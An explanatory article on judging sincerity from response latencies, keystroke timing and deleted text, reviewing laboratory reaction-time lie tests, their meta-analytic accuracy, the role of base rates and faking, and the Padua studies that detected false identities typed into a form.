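# Inferring deception and hidden attitudes from response timing and editing traces

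## What is recorded, and how it becomes a judgement about a person

When a person answers a question on a computer or phone, software can record not only the answer but also how long the person waited before typing, the order and timing of the keystrokes, and which words the person deleted. Survey researchers call these records of the answering process paradata. Researchers and companies use them to judge whether an answer is sincere or to infer the attitude behind it, and AI systems have begun to draw similar conclusions.

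*Lying Takes Time*, a review by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues of experiments on the speed of lies, traces the idea that response times can reveal deception to the word-association tests of the early twentieth century. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria timed crime suspects as they responded to words connected with the crime, and reported in 1932 that guilty suspects' response times were longer and more variable. Other researchers who tried variants of the method found no robust difference between lies and truths. Interest was low from about 1940 to 1990 and returned as computers made precise timing easy.

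### One answer and its log

Suppose an online job application asks, "Have you ever taken anything from a workplace without permission?" An applicant types "Only once", stops, deletes it, types "No, never" and submits the form. The employer receives the answer "No, never". A script running in the page could also send the following.

| Trace | What it measures | In this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response latency | Time from the question's appearance to the first key press (in some studies, to the finished answer) | 6.2 seconds |
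| Hold time | Time from pressing a key to releasing it | About 0.1 seconds per key |
| Gap between keys | Time from one key to the next | Mostly 0.2 seconds, but 4.1 seconds after "Only once" |
| Deletions | Characters the person removes, and the text they formed | Nine characters |
| Changed answer | One choice or wording replacing another | "Only once" becomes "No, never" |
| Time before submitting | Time from the last key to the submit button | 4.5 seconds |
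| Window switching | Departures to another tab or program | None |

Researchers refer to hold times and gaps as keystroke dynamics. The editing trace consists of deletions, corrections, changed answers and text typed but never sent.

Most of these traces can be recorded without special equipment. The 2026 draft on browser events from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, requires browsers to send the page one signal when the user presses a key and another when the user releases it. A script can calculate the intervals by recording the time of each signal and subtracting. In *Keystroke Dynamics*, a survey of systems that recognise people by their typing, Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023) count six measures from any two successive keys: two hold times, and four intervals from the press or release of one key to the press or release of the next. A page can save deleted wording just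 as easily. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) describes an essay-writing page that saves the whole text, with the time, whenever the writer presses backspace.

How much data an analyst gets depends on where the recording happens. Kunz and Hadler (2020), in *Web Paradata in Survey Research*, explain that most survey software records on the server by default, and the server registers only when a page is loaded and when it is submitted. For the applicant, that would give a single figure of about twenty seconds, including transmission time. A script in the applicant's browser records every action in between. Many surveys record an intermediate amount of detail. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India*, for example, stores the first click, last click, submission time and number of clicks for each page.

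Many websites already have the means to record typing. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) ran an automated browser over 15,000 websites and found that 38.52% had third-party scripts listening for keystrokes, often without the user's awareness. On at least 3.18% of the sites, such a script sent typed text to an outside server before the user submitted anything. These scripts mostly serve analytics, advertising or security, so the figures show how many sites could collect an applicant's deleted words, but they don't measure how many try to judge sincerity from them.

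### From trace to attribute

A judgement about the applicant takes two inferences. An analyst infers a mental process from the trace, such as effort, hesitation or a conflict between two answers, and then infers an attribute from that process. The attribute may belong to the answer (it is a lie) or to the person (the applicant is dishonest, or doesn't consider theft serious). Dishonesty is a latent trait, which means an analyst can only infer it, not observe it directly. In the applicant's log, an analyst would take a four-second pause and a deletion as signs of a conflict between two answers, and the conflict as a sign of a concealed theft.

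An innocent explanation fits the log equally well and could produce identical timings, to the millisecond. The applicant may have remembered taking a laptop home, typed "Only once", then recalled that the manager had agreed to it and corrected the answer.

The first alternative explanation for a slow response is the device that recorded it. *The timing mega-study* cites tests in which an electrically driven plunger pressed touchscreens and keyboards at known moments. Browsers registered the press 50 to 70 milliseconds late in most set-ups and 133 milliseconds late in one. *IDLaS-NL*, which describes a set of online language tests, cites average delays of 71 to 87 milliseconds across platforms. A constant delay cancels out when an analyst compares one person's answers on one device, but not when the analyst compares applicants on different devices. In that case the delay can be as large as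 the whole difference in response time between lies and truths in some experiments, though it is too short to explain a pause of four seconds.

The writing system also affects what is logged. In an example from the W3C draft, a Japanese writer who wants the character for "city" types *s* and *i* and presses a conversion key. The software first offers "poem", which sounds the same, so the writer presses the key again and accepts the second suggestion. The log then holds five key presses and a discarded word, even though the writer never changed their mind.

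Longer pauses raise a different difficulty, because people do different things during them. Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Combining heavy-tailed keystroke dynamics with eye tracking reveals temporal flexibility*, recorded 131,718 gaps between keystrokes from 55 students typing solutions to six physics problems, and tracked their eyes at the same time. During the shortest gaps, the students spent about 84% of their viewing time on the answer box. In pauses of more than about 17 seconds, they spent 23% of it there and 51% on the problem's graph. Without the eye tracker, an analyst would have known only how long each pause lasted. Students with relatively fewer very long pauses did better on one of the six problems, but Dinc and colleagues found no reliable relation on the other five. An applicant filling in a job form can pause to reread a question, and in a keystroke log that looks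 the same as wavering.

Survey research has the longest list of competing interpretations. Kunz and Hadler collect studies that variously treat a long response time as a sign of a badly designed question, confusion, distraction, missing knowledge, an unstable attitude, or particular care. For knowledge questions, some researchers treat a long response time as evidence that the respondent looked up the answer, while others treat a short one that way. A changed answer can likewise indicate guessing, confusion, or an effort to find the most fitting option. Kunz and Hadler advise analysts to start from a theory and to check one measure against others, but checking is less useful when the measures share a cause. A single honest correction produces both the applicant's pause and the applicant's deletion, so the two are not independent evidence.

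Researchers may also treat missing keystroke data as a sign of tampering. In an experiment reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers blocked copying and pasting for 51 survey participants to keep out answers written by AI. They received no keystroke data for 13.7% of the responses and suspected that participants had altered or disabled the script. They may well be right, since no data were missing in the other conditions, where participants had no block to get around. But a missing log does not prove tampering. Kunz and Hadler found that about 1.5% of respondents in ordinary online panels had switched off the browser function that such scripts need.

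Inferring an attribute from a mental process is no safer. Even if the analyst could establish that the applicant felt torn, the applicant might have been torn over wording, over whether a borrowed stapler counts, or over how an employer would take a truthful answer. Suchotzki and colleagues cite the "Othello error", named after Shakespeare's character, who took his wife's distress as a sign of guilt when it could equally have been an honest person's fear of not being believed.

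### Why lying might take longer

In *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) set out a theory of why lying takes more effort, called the activation-decision-construction model. A question brings the true answer to mind, usually automatically. The person decides to lie based on that truth and the situation. They then have to hold the truth back while building a coherent, plausible false answer, and finally deliver it. Deciding, holding back and building all add to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, which should make the answer slower. Laboratory studies do find that lies are slower on average.

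Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, tried to separate these operations using a task with almost no content. In one experiment, 19 students saw a red or blue square and, on instruction, named either its colour or the other one. True answers began after 759 milliseconds on average and lies after 823. With two colours, only one lie is possible and the liar has nothing to invent, so Williams and colleagues attribute the 64-millisecond difference to holding back the truth. In a later experiment with 36 students, a third colour gave the liar two false answers to choose from. Lies slowed from 866 to 937 milliseconds while true answers stayed at about 810, which fits the idea that constructing a lie takes additional time.

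Contrary to the model's prediction, letting students choose whether to lie reduced the difference in response time between lies and truths. The difference vanished in one experiment and shrank from 94 to 62 milliseconds in another, mainly because students told the truth more slowly when they chose to than when they were instructed to. Williams and colleagues suggest that a person who considers lying and decides against it has to hold back the lie. If so, an applicant who is tempted to lie but tells the truth will also answer slowly.

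*An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* reports the opposite pattern from 23 participants. Freely chosen lies took 552 milliseconds and freely chosen truths 502, while ordered lies and truths hardly differed. The tasks differed greatly, however. The students naming colours had no opponent to fool, and they made their choice before the square appeared, so timing began only after they had decided. The disagreement therefore refutes neither result, but it leaves open how large a difference to expect from people who choose to lie, as any lying applicant would.

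Preparation weakens the link further. In an expanded version of the model, Walczyk and colleagues replace "deciding to lie" with remembering to lie and "construction" with recall, and both take less effort than improvising. An applicant who expects the question can have "No, never" ready. People also have the most trouble lying about facts they are used to stating, such as their own name. *When deception becomes easy* notes that recent theories no longer claim that lying is always harder than telling the truth, and instead let its difficulty vary with the context. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* adds that some people are better at lying than others. The cognitive account is a reasonable explanation of an average difference in response time under controlled conditions, but it gives no time above which an answer must be a lie.

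### Insincere, careless or mistaken

An answer can be untrue without being a lie. *When deception becomes easy* gives a dictionary definition of a lie as an untrue statement made "with intent to deceive". Social desirability bias is broader and covers any tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Bell and Bishai (2021) point out in *Can you repeat the question?* that it can lead people to report too much of a sensitive behaviour as well as too little. Some of these respondents are lying, while others have adjusted a memory in their own favour and believe the result.

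A careless respondent is not trying to create any impression, and may not have read the question. The usual sign of carelessness is a fast answer. Kunz and Hadler link very short response times to habits such as ticking the same option all the way down a list. *Detecting inattentive respondents by machine learning* also treats fast responding as a sign of inattention, though its survey system could measure only the total time, which includes any time a respondent spends away from the survey. Carelessness should thus shorten response times, whereas lying should lengthen them, so an analyst who flags only slow answers as insincere will miss careless ones.

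People may also hold attitudes without knowing it. A manager might say that she has no preference between older and younger applicants, and believe it, while a timed sorting test suggests that she has one. Even if the test were perfect, her answer would not be a lie, because she believes it.

### Checking the inference

To find out how often a method errs, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether an answer was true. Williams and colleagues had it because they knew the colour of the square. The employer lacks it and could run the form for years without learning how many flagged applicants had told the truth.

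The method also needs a baseline, which is a set of responses, from the same person or from other people, with which the analyst compares the suspect one. Suchotzki and colleagues report a consensus that no response is unique to lying, so a measurement can't be interpreted on its own. If the applicant takes six seconds over every question, 6.2 seconds over this one is unremarkable. Choosing a baseline is difficult because a question about theft is more threatening than a question about one's address, even for honest people. Polygraph examiners have long struggled with this. In their most common procedure, as Walczyk and colleagues describe it, they compare reactions to the crime under investigation with reactions to questions that most people tend to lie about, such as whether the examinee has ever stolen anything from the workplace. This baseline question is nearly the same as the suspect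 question on the job form.

Researchers usually report how well two groups of responses separate as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by a standard deviation (a measure of spread). The choice of standard deviation changes what *d* means. In the first colour experiment, lies took 64 milliseconds longer. The students' average speeds had a standard deviation of about 111 milliseconds, which gives a *d* of 0.58. The delay varied less from student to student, with a standard deviation of about 60 milliseconds (calculated from the published test statistic), which gives a *d* of 1.07.

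An analyst who knows only how fast a stranger answered has to use the effect size of 0.58. If the times follow a bell curve and lies are as common as truths, the best possible cut-off would be right about 61% of the time. An analyst who also has the same person's truthful times can use the effect size of 1.07, which implies that about 86% of people are slower on average when they lie. Both calculations rest on averages over up to 64 truthful answers and 64 lies, while the job form supplies only one answer.

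The analyst turns a measurement into a verdict by setting a threshold, for instance by flagging every pause longer than three seconds. Shadman and colleagues describe the trade-off this creates in systems that recognise users by their typing, where a stricter setting keeps out more impostors but also locks out more rightful users. In lie detection, a shorter pause limit catches more liars but also produces more false positives, meaning sincere answers or people flagged as insincere.

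The probability that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are insincere. If 5% of 1,000 answers are insincere and a test correctly classifies 90% of both the sincere and the insincere answers, it will flag 45 of the 50 insincere answers and 95 of the 950 sincere ones. Of those 140 flags, 45 are correct, or about 32%.

| Insincere answers among 1,000 | Insincere answers flagged | Sincere answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
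|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the probability of insincerity to 32%. That may justify asking the applicant a follow-up question, but it is a poor reason to reject them, because about two in three of the people flagged would have answered sincerely. For at least half the flags to be correct, with the test still catching 45 of the 50 insincere answers, it could wrongly flag no more than 45 of the 950 sincere ones, or just under 5%.

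Experiments often match the top row of the table. Williams and colleagues instructed participants to give as many lies as truths. That is a sensible design for measuring a difference in speed, but accuracy on an evenly split sample is a poor guide to how many flags would be correct among real applicants. To work that out, the employer would need to know how many applicants lie on the form, which it can't learn without the ground truth it lacks.

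## Reaction-time lie tests in the laboratory

Unlike the employer, laboratory researchers know which answers are true, because they arrange or record the facts beforehand. They also have a baseline, because they can time the same person telling the truth and lying dozens of times. Most of this research uses one of three computer tests.

### The Concealed Information Test

An examiner uses the Concealed Information Test to find out whether a person recognises a detail that only a guilty person should know. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, gave it to students who had just taken an online quiz. Almost nobody could answer two of the ten questions without looking them up, so a student who recognised those answers had probably cheated.

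Suppose one correct answer was Rome. The examiner hides this word, the *probe*, among four equally plausible wrong answers: Paris, Vienna, London and Berlin. A sixth city, Madrid, is the *target*, which the student learns just before the test. The cities appear on the screen one at a time in random order, and the student has to press "yes" for Madrid and "no" for everything else. A student who looked up the answer lies by pressing "no" for Rome, while to a student who never knew it, Rome looks like another wrong answer. The target makes students read each word, because otherwise they could press "no" every time.

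The full test used four quiz questions, and each of the 24 words appeared 20 times. A warning appeared whenever a student took longer than 800 milliseconds. The score is the student's average time for the probes minus the average time for the irrelevant words. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (Klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual explanation for a positive score as a conflict between finding the word familiar and having to deny it.

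### The Sheffield Lie Test

In the Sheffield Lie Test, people lie and tell the truth about the same statements. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* describes one version. Participants first marked which of 72 everyday actions, such as buying a newspaper, they had done that day. Statements about some of these actions then appeared on a screen with the labels "Yes" and "No". Participants had to answer truthfully when the labels were one colour, such as yellow, and lie when they were another, such as blue. The colour changed after every six statements. Each of 36 statements appeared once in each colour, so the researchers could compare a person's lie about an action with the same person's truth about it, without differences in the length or wording of the statements affecting the comparison.

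The design requires people to lie on command, which a suspect has no reason to do. Suchotzki and colleagues describe a 2008 attempt to adapt it, in which a suspect admitted to the allegations in one block of questions and denied them in another. The response times suggested innocence, but nobody could check the result because the truth of the case was unknown.

### The autobiographical Implicit Association Test

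The autobiographical Implicit Association Test is meant to show which of two accounts of a person's past is true. It adapts a sorting test that psychologists use to study attitudes. *The autobiographical IAT* (Agosta and Sartori, 2013) gives the example of someone who spent Christmas in either Paris or New York. The person sorts sentences as fast as possible with two keys, in five blocks, and the examiner never asks which city it was.

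In the first block, the person sorts sentences that are obviously true or false at that moment, such as "I am in front of a computer" and "I am climbing a mountain". In the second, they sort sentences about the two trips. The third block mixes the two kinds, so that true sentences might share a key with Paris sentences. In the fifth, true sentences share a key with New York sentences instead. Someone who went to Paris should find the third block easier, because everything on the "true" key is true. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains that the score, called *D*, comes largely from subtracting the times in the third block from those in the fifth, with a penalty for errors.

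The same review reports 91% accuracy for identifying genuine memories. But Suchotzki and colleagues note that the test's developers ran most of the studies behind such figures. *Detecting cocaine use?* reports that the test produced false positives in a real-world setting.

### How much slower lies are

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants to estimate how much longer, on average, people take to lie than to tell the truth. They accepted only studies that timed answers by computer, compared each person's lies with the same person's truths, and included at least 20 of each. In the 90 studies with usable average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer.

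| Test | Studies | Studies with average times | Extra time for lies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed Information Test | 34 | 32 | 49 ms | 41 to 57 ms |
| Sheffield Lie Test | 55 | 47 | 180 ms | 151 to 209 ms |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | 9 | 3 | 149 ms | 53 to 245 ms |
| Tests with different questions for lies and truths | 16 | 8 | 106 ms | 67 to 145 ms |

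The delay measured in one test can't be used to predict the delay in another. The Concealed Information Test has the shortest delay but an effect size of 1.30, probably because people vary little in speed when they press a key for single words against a deadline. The autobiographical test has a delay three times as long and the smallest effect size, 0.82. The other designs did not differ reliably from the Concealed Information Test in effect size.

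Across all 114 studies, *d* was 1.26. This is probably too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones. Consistent with this bias, Suchotzki and colleagues found that the smaller published studies tended to report stronger results. They estimated that 23 studies were missing, filled in plausible values for them, and got a corrected *d* of 1.05. Studies that recorded response times only as a side measure, for instance during a brain scan, support the lower figure. Their publication depended less on the response times, and their *d* was 1.06.

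Effect sizes varied widely around this average, and about 84% of the variation among studies reflected real differences rather than chance. In the Concealed Information Test, lies about important details, such as a person's own name, gave a *d* of 1.60, compared with 0.74 for trivial ones. Effects were also smaller when researchers urged participants to lie convincingly, but this difference is hard to interpret because those studies also tended to use particular tests.

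The direction of the effect was far more consistent than its size. Truths were not significantly slower than lies in any of the 114 studies. Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one outlier in which truths were slower, with a *d* of −6.9. In that study only true answers could be "yes", and "yes" was correct one time in ten, so the participants may have been slow to press the rarer key.

Later experiments have also found that lying takes longer than telling the truth. In *Cortical oscillations and event-related brain potentials*, a 2024 study of brain activity, almost all 44 participants were markedly slower when lying, and the gap did not systematically grow or shrink during the session. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (2026) still attributes the delay mainly to holding back the truth, switching between truth and lie, and keeping both in mind.

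### What an effect size of 1.05 means

The *d* of 1.05 describes differences within people, like the 1.07 in the first colour experiment. To convert it into a figure for comparing strangers, an analyst needs the correlation between people's average truthful and average lying times. That correlation was about 0.88 in the studies that reported it (0.70 for the autobiographical test), and Suchotzki and colleagues used 0.88 for those that did not.

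If lying times and truthful times vary equally, the effect size between persons is:

*d* between persons = 1.05 × √(2 × (1 − 0.88)) ≈ 0.51

A *d* of 1.05 within persons implies that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie. With a *d* of 0.51 between persons, an analyst who used average response times to judge whether strangers were lying would be right about 60% of the time. Both percentages are within about a percentage point of those from the colour experiment, so that small study gave a typical result.

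These figures assume bell curves, equal spreads, equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, and a correlation of 0.88 throughout. The last assumption matters most, since reported correlations varied from study to study. A correlation of 0.70 would raise the between-person *d* to 0.81 and the accuracy to about 66%. All the figures are also based on averages of at least 20 answers.

The 2024 experiment's published statistics allow a rough check on the conversion. They imply a *d* of about 1.4 within persons and 0.7 between persons. Almost every participant responded more slowly when lying, but an analyst classifying strangers as lying or truthful by their average response times would have been right only about 64% of the time.

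An examiner using a Concealed Information Test is better placed than this analyst because the score already compares each person with themselves. A 2016 review cited by Suchotzki and colleagues measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Chance gives 0.50, and the timed test reached 0.82 across 981 people. Other versions scored 0.85 when they measured sweating, 0.88 for brain potentials and 0.94 for blood flow in the brain, though the last figure comes from only 134 people.

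The area of 0.82 matches the effect size (*d*) of 1.30 if innocent people's scores centre on zero and spread as widely as guilty people's. Under those assumptions, the best single cut-off would classify about 74% of each group correctly. If 5% of those tested were guilty, an examiner who tested 1,000 people would flag 37 of the 50 guilty people and 247 of the 950 innocent ones, so only about 13% of the flags would be correct.

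### Why interviews give a different result

The delay almost disappears in interviews. Suchotzki and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies, which found *d* values of 0.02 and 0.13. *Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017) cites a third, which found 0.18. If 0.18 is taken as the difference between one group of people who lie and another who tell the truth, an analyst could classify them correctly about 54% of the time.

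Suchotzki and colleagues mainly blame the measurement. Interview researchers often used stopwatches, did not ask people to answer as quickly as possible, and timed only a few answers from each person. Those conditions make it easy to miss a delay of a tenth of a second. None of the interview studies in the two older meta-analyses met the standards for the 114 computer studies.

Part of the gap also comes from how the effect sizes are calculated. Many interview studies compare liars with other people who tell the truth, so their results should be compared with a figure closer to 0.51 than to 1.05. The meta-analysis that found 0.18 reported larger effects when the same people both lied and told the truth. It also found no reliable difference when people had time to prepare, and real suspects usually have that time.

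However, better measurement does not guarantee that the delay will return. Mapala and colleagues tested 40 students in a virtual-reality airport, with timing precise to the millisecond. Each student packed a bag, put on a headset and faced an armed security guard who asked 16 yes-or-no questions. Half had packed a hammer, scissors, lighter fluid and a large bottle of liquid, and were told to lie about them. Eight questions were about such items. All the students were supposed to answer the other eight truthfully, including "Are you currently a student?"

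The liars answered faster when they lied (0.84 seconds on average) than when they told the truth (0.95 seconds). Students with nothing to hide took 0.93 seconds on both sets of questions, so the questions do not explain the difference. Mapala and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no lie at a checkpoint takes little invention, and that liars may hurry, deliberately or not, to seem confident.

A simpler explanation may be that timing started only when the guard finished speaking, so a student with scissors in the bag could recognise a question about sharp objects halfway through and have "no" ready. Suchotzki and colleagues excluded computer studies that let people prepare answers in this way. The airport experiment was also small, with only eight lies from each liar, and the liars' answers to the critical questions were not significantly faster than those of the honest students. It is therefore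 weak evidence that liars are generally faster, but it does count against any rule that treats slowness as the sign of a lie, because anyone applying that rule would have cleared these liars.

Police officers don't agree on what to expect either. In a survey cited by Mapala and colleagues, 38% of US officers thought people tell planned lies faster than truths, and 37% thought they tell them more slowly.

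One response is to ask questions the liar hasn't prepared for. Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews*, had 30 people memorise a false identity and 30 answer honestly. They mixed expected questions about identity with unexpected ones, and analysed response latency and errors. The approach relies on the interviewer thinking of a question that the liar hasn't rehearsed.

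### Lies that people choose to tell

Most participants in these studies lied because an experimenter told them to, so lying broke no rules. When participants choose for themselves whether to lie, a wrong answer may be either a lie or a mistake. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* describes a version of the Sheffield test for offenders in which, on some trials, they could choose, and pressed a "truth" or "lie" key before the question appeared. The researchers could tell lies from mistakes only because the offenders had announced each lie in advance.

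Geven and colleagues gave students a chance to cheat without telling them to. They promised extra course credit for a perfect quiz score, told the students to work alone, and kept them on the quiz page for ten minutes, long enough to search for the two obscure answers. About three-quarters of these students got both answers right, and the researchers classed them as cheats. Geven and colleagues told another group to cheat.

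| Group | Hard answers (probes) | Irrelevant words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on their own initiative (142) | 493 ms | 472 ms | 21 ms |
| Cheated on instruction (107) | 499 ms | 475 ms | 24 ms |
| Did not know the hard answers (45) | 483 ms | 481 ms | 2 ms |

The two groups of cheats did not differ reliably. The area under the curve was 0.73 for those who chose to cheat and 0.78 for those who followed instructions. This is good evidence that the test does not depend on artificial, instructed cheating. However, the researchers told everyone to hide what they knew during the timed test and offered a reward for success, so the experiment did not test freely chosen lies. The colour-naming and game experiments gave conflicting results, so it is still unclear whether choosing to lie changes the delay.

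The quiz results also show that the test can detect hidden knowledge that was acquired honestly. The probes included the answers to two easy questions, which nearly everyone knew. Students who had not cheated were 17 milliseconds slower to deny those answers than to reject the irrelevant words, because the instruction to hide what they knew was enough to slow them down. An innocent suspect who has read about the murder weapon in a newspaper could respond in the same way.

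Geven and colleagues also discarded the results of 58 of the 352 students with test data, about one in six, because those students got at least half of the target words wrong. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to people who can do the task and make an effort. An examiner would need a policy for everyone else, and treating too many errors as suspicious would create more false positives.

Evidence from outside universities is scarce. Only four of the 114 studies in the meta-analysis tested clinical or forensic groups. In *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer (2019) later gave the test to 27 prisoners and 25 matched controls, and found that response times separated crime-related from unrelated details well. However, the crime was imaginary, so the prisoners faced no consequences if the test detected them.

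### Faking and practice

A person can beat a timing test by slowing down on the truthful answers, which removes the difference the examiner is looking for. Suchotzki and colleagues analysed 17 further studies in which researchers had explained the test or taught participants how to beat it. The paper reports 348 participants in its abstract but 384 in its text. The average effect fell to a *d* of 0.13 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.43), so on average the tests could no longer reliably separate lies from truths.

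Nine of those studies used the autobiographical test, which may be the easiest to fake. Its two crucial pairings come in separate blocks, so a person can slow down for an entire block. In the other tests, lies and truths usually come in random order, so a faker has to decide whether to slow down at each word. Participants needed to know how the test works to fake it successfully, and those whom researchers only urged to lie convincingly still showed a large delay.

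A response deadline can prevent faking. *How Vulnerable is the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test to Faking?* (2021) reports three experiments in which guilty participants received instructions for appearing innocent. It found a large faking effect when there was no deadline (*d* = 1.06) and none when participants had to answer within a time limit. The third experiment compared the two conditions directly and gave the same result. A deadline suits a test in which people press one of two keys, but an employer can hardly impose an 800-millisecond limit on an applicant who has to read a question and type a sentence. An applicant who knows that the form records pauses can therefore pause throughout.

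Practice can speed up lies. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which participants who were told to speed up reduced the gap between lies and truths. The gap disappeared in a group that also practised 360 additional lies. In their own study, Mazzuca and colleagues tested whether an unrelated exercise would help. Sixteen people practised pressing the key on the side opposite to a signal, and their average delay for lies fell from 584 to 392 milliseconds. The researchers took this as a sign that practice in overriding one impulse helps with overriding another. But the delay also fell in a group that did no exercise, from 539 to 418 milliseconds. Although that drop was not statistically reliable, simply repeating the test may account for much of the improvement.

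### Making the task harder

If lying takes mental effort, a second task should impair liars more than truth-tellers. Aldert Vrij and colleagues proposed this in 2006 as a way to improve lie detection. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested the idea on 21 response-time studies with 792 participants. Most of the studies added mental load with an extra task, such as remembering a string of letters, while others used time pressure, stress, lack of sleep or questions in a foreign language.

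Under load, the average gap between truth and lie response times shrank slightly, from 186 milliseconds (1,019 for truths and 1,205 for lies) to 147 (1,054 and 1,201). Two of the 21 studies found the predicted widening, eight found a significant narrowing, and eleven found no significant change. The narrowing was clearest in unpublished studies, so a search confined to journals would have missed most of it. The result applies to timed computer tests and does not settle whether load helps an interviewer who is listening to what people say.

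More recent work has not supported the idea either. Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, again found that lies were slower than truths. However, the effect of load differed between their two experiments, and they questioned whether their method of adding load had worked.

In the pooled studies, the extra load slowed honest answers by 35 milliseconds but barely changed the speed of lies. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that people have more trouble retrieving the truth when they are mentally busy. An honest applicant who fills in a form while doing something else may therefore look more like a liar.

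## False identities typed into a form: the Padua experiments

The Concealed Information Test requires the examiner to know the true detail, so a website that has only what a person typed can't use it on someone who signs up under a false name. Researchers at the University of Padua have tried to detect false identities without knowing the real ones. In *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018) report distinguishing liars from truth-tellers with around 95% accuracy as participants typed answers into a form.

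The title refers to the distinction between overt and covert lie detection. In overt lie detection, people know they are taking a test, as with a polygraph or the reaction-time tests. In covert lie detection, they don't know that anyone is assessing their honesty. Monaro and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, because a website could apply it while people fill in an ordinary form. But the experiment did not recreate that situation, since all the participants had signed consent forms and the researchers had told the liars to lie.

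### Eighteen questions

The researchers recruited 40 students to build the lie detector and another 20 to test it. Half of each group lied. Each liar received an Italian identity card with their own photograph and invented personal details, and had to recall the details correctly twice, with mental arithmetic in between. Everyone then typed answers to 18 questions on the same laptop. The liars answered according to the card, except on four control questions about things the experimenter could see or check.

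The table gives the results for the first 40 people.

| Type of question | Examples | Wrong answers, truth-tellers | Wrong answers, liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (4) | Gender, hair colour | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Expected (8) | Name, year of birth, home address | 0 of 160 | 3 of 160 |
| Unexpected (6) | Age, zodiac sign, region of birth | 3 of 120 | 81 of 120 |

An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the identity the person was claiming, whether real or invented. Spelling mistakes did not count.

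The expected questions asked for details on the card, which the liars had rehearsed. The unexpected questions asked for facts that follow from those details. One false card, for instance, gave the date of birth as 2 December 1988. People born on that day usually know they are Sagittarians without thinking about the date. The liar had memorised the date but not the sign, so had to recall the date, work out which sign covers early December, and avoid typing their real sign. The liar answered "Capricorn", which doesn't begin until later in the month.

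Interviewers already used this unexpected-question technique against rehearsed lies. It tests how well people know the identity they claim, so an honest person who doesn't follow astrology could also fail. Monaro and colleagues acknowledge that the zodiac question would not suit every culture, but the questions can be adapted. Monaro's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection in the Future*, describes a related test in which people clicked answers with a mouse. After the researchers replaced Italian regions with German states, programs trained on Italians correctly classified between 85% and 100% of 20 German speakers.

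Truth-tellers also make more mistakes when the questions are harder. In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, Monaro, Zampieri and colleagues (2020) had people accept or reject 40 unexpected statements, such as "My last name contains double letters", by pressing a key. Truth-tellers got 11% of them wrong on average and liars 32%. In the typing experiment, the figures were 2.5% and 67.5%.

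### What gave the liars away

The researchers calculated 62 measures for each person, most of them averages over the 18 answers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that liars and truth-tellers differed reliably only in the number of wrong answers, the time before the first key press, and the total time taken to answer. The groups did not differ reliably in hold times or the gaps between keys, the measures the method is named after.

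The paper reports the time before the first key press for one typical truth-teller (1,649 milliseconds) and one typical liar (3,508 milliseconds). The group averages in Monaro's thesis are higher, at 2,406 and 4,932 milliseconds. All four figures are adjusted for how hard the question was to read. The averages differ by about 2.5 seconds, more than twenty times the average delay in the laboratory tests, which fits the idea that the liars were working out answers as well as holding back the truth. The groups still overlapped. The truth-tellers' times had a standard deviation of 844 milliseconds, so if they follow a bell curve, about one truth-teller in ten was slower than the paper's typical liar.

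To turn these differences into a verdict, the researchers trained four kinds of classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort people into groups. The classifiers used five measures:

- the number of wrong answers
- the time before the first key press
- the time from the first key press to pressing Enter
- the average writing time per character
- the pause between the last key and Enter

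The researchers first checked the classifiers by cross-validation. They divided the 40 people into ten groups of four, trained each classifier on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 97.5%, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on the 20 new people ranged from 90% to 100%. The average was about 94% in both cases.

Monaro and colleagues then removed the measures one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell to about 80% in cross-validation and 68% on the new people when they left out wrong answers, but stayed at around 90% or higher when they left out the time before the first key press. The mouse experiment in Monaro's thesis showed the same pattern. Wrong answers alone were enough to classify about 99% of the test group correctly, compared with 55% to 70% for mouse movements alone.

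The most useful part of the method therefore doesn't require recording anyone's typing. A website, or a clerk with a paper form, can ask for a full date of birth and a zodiac sign and check whether they match. Timing adds something, but the headline figure of 95% is a poor guide to how much can be inferred from a pause alone.

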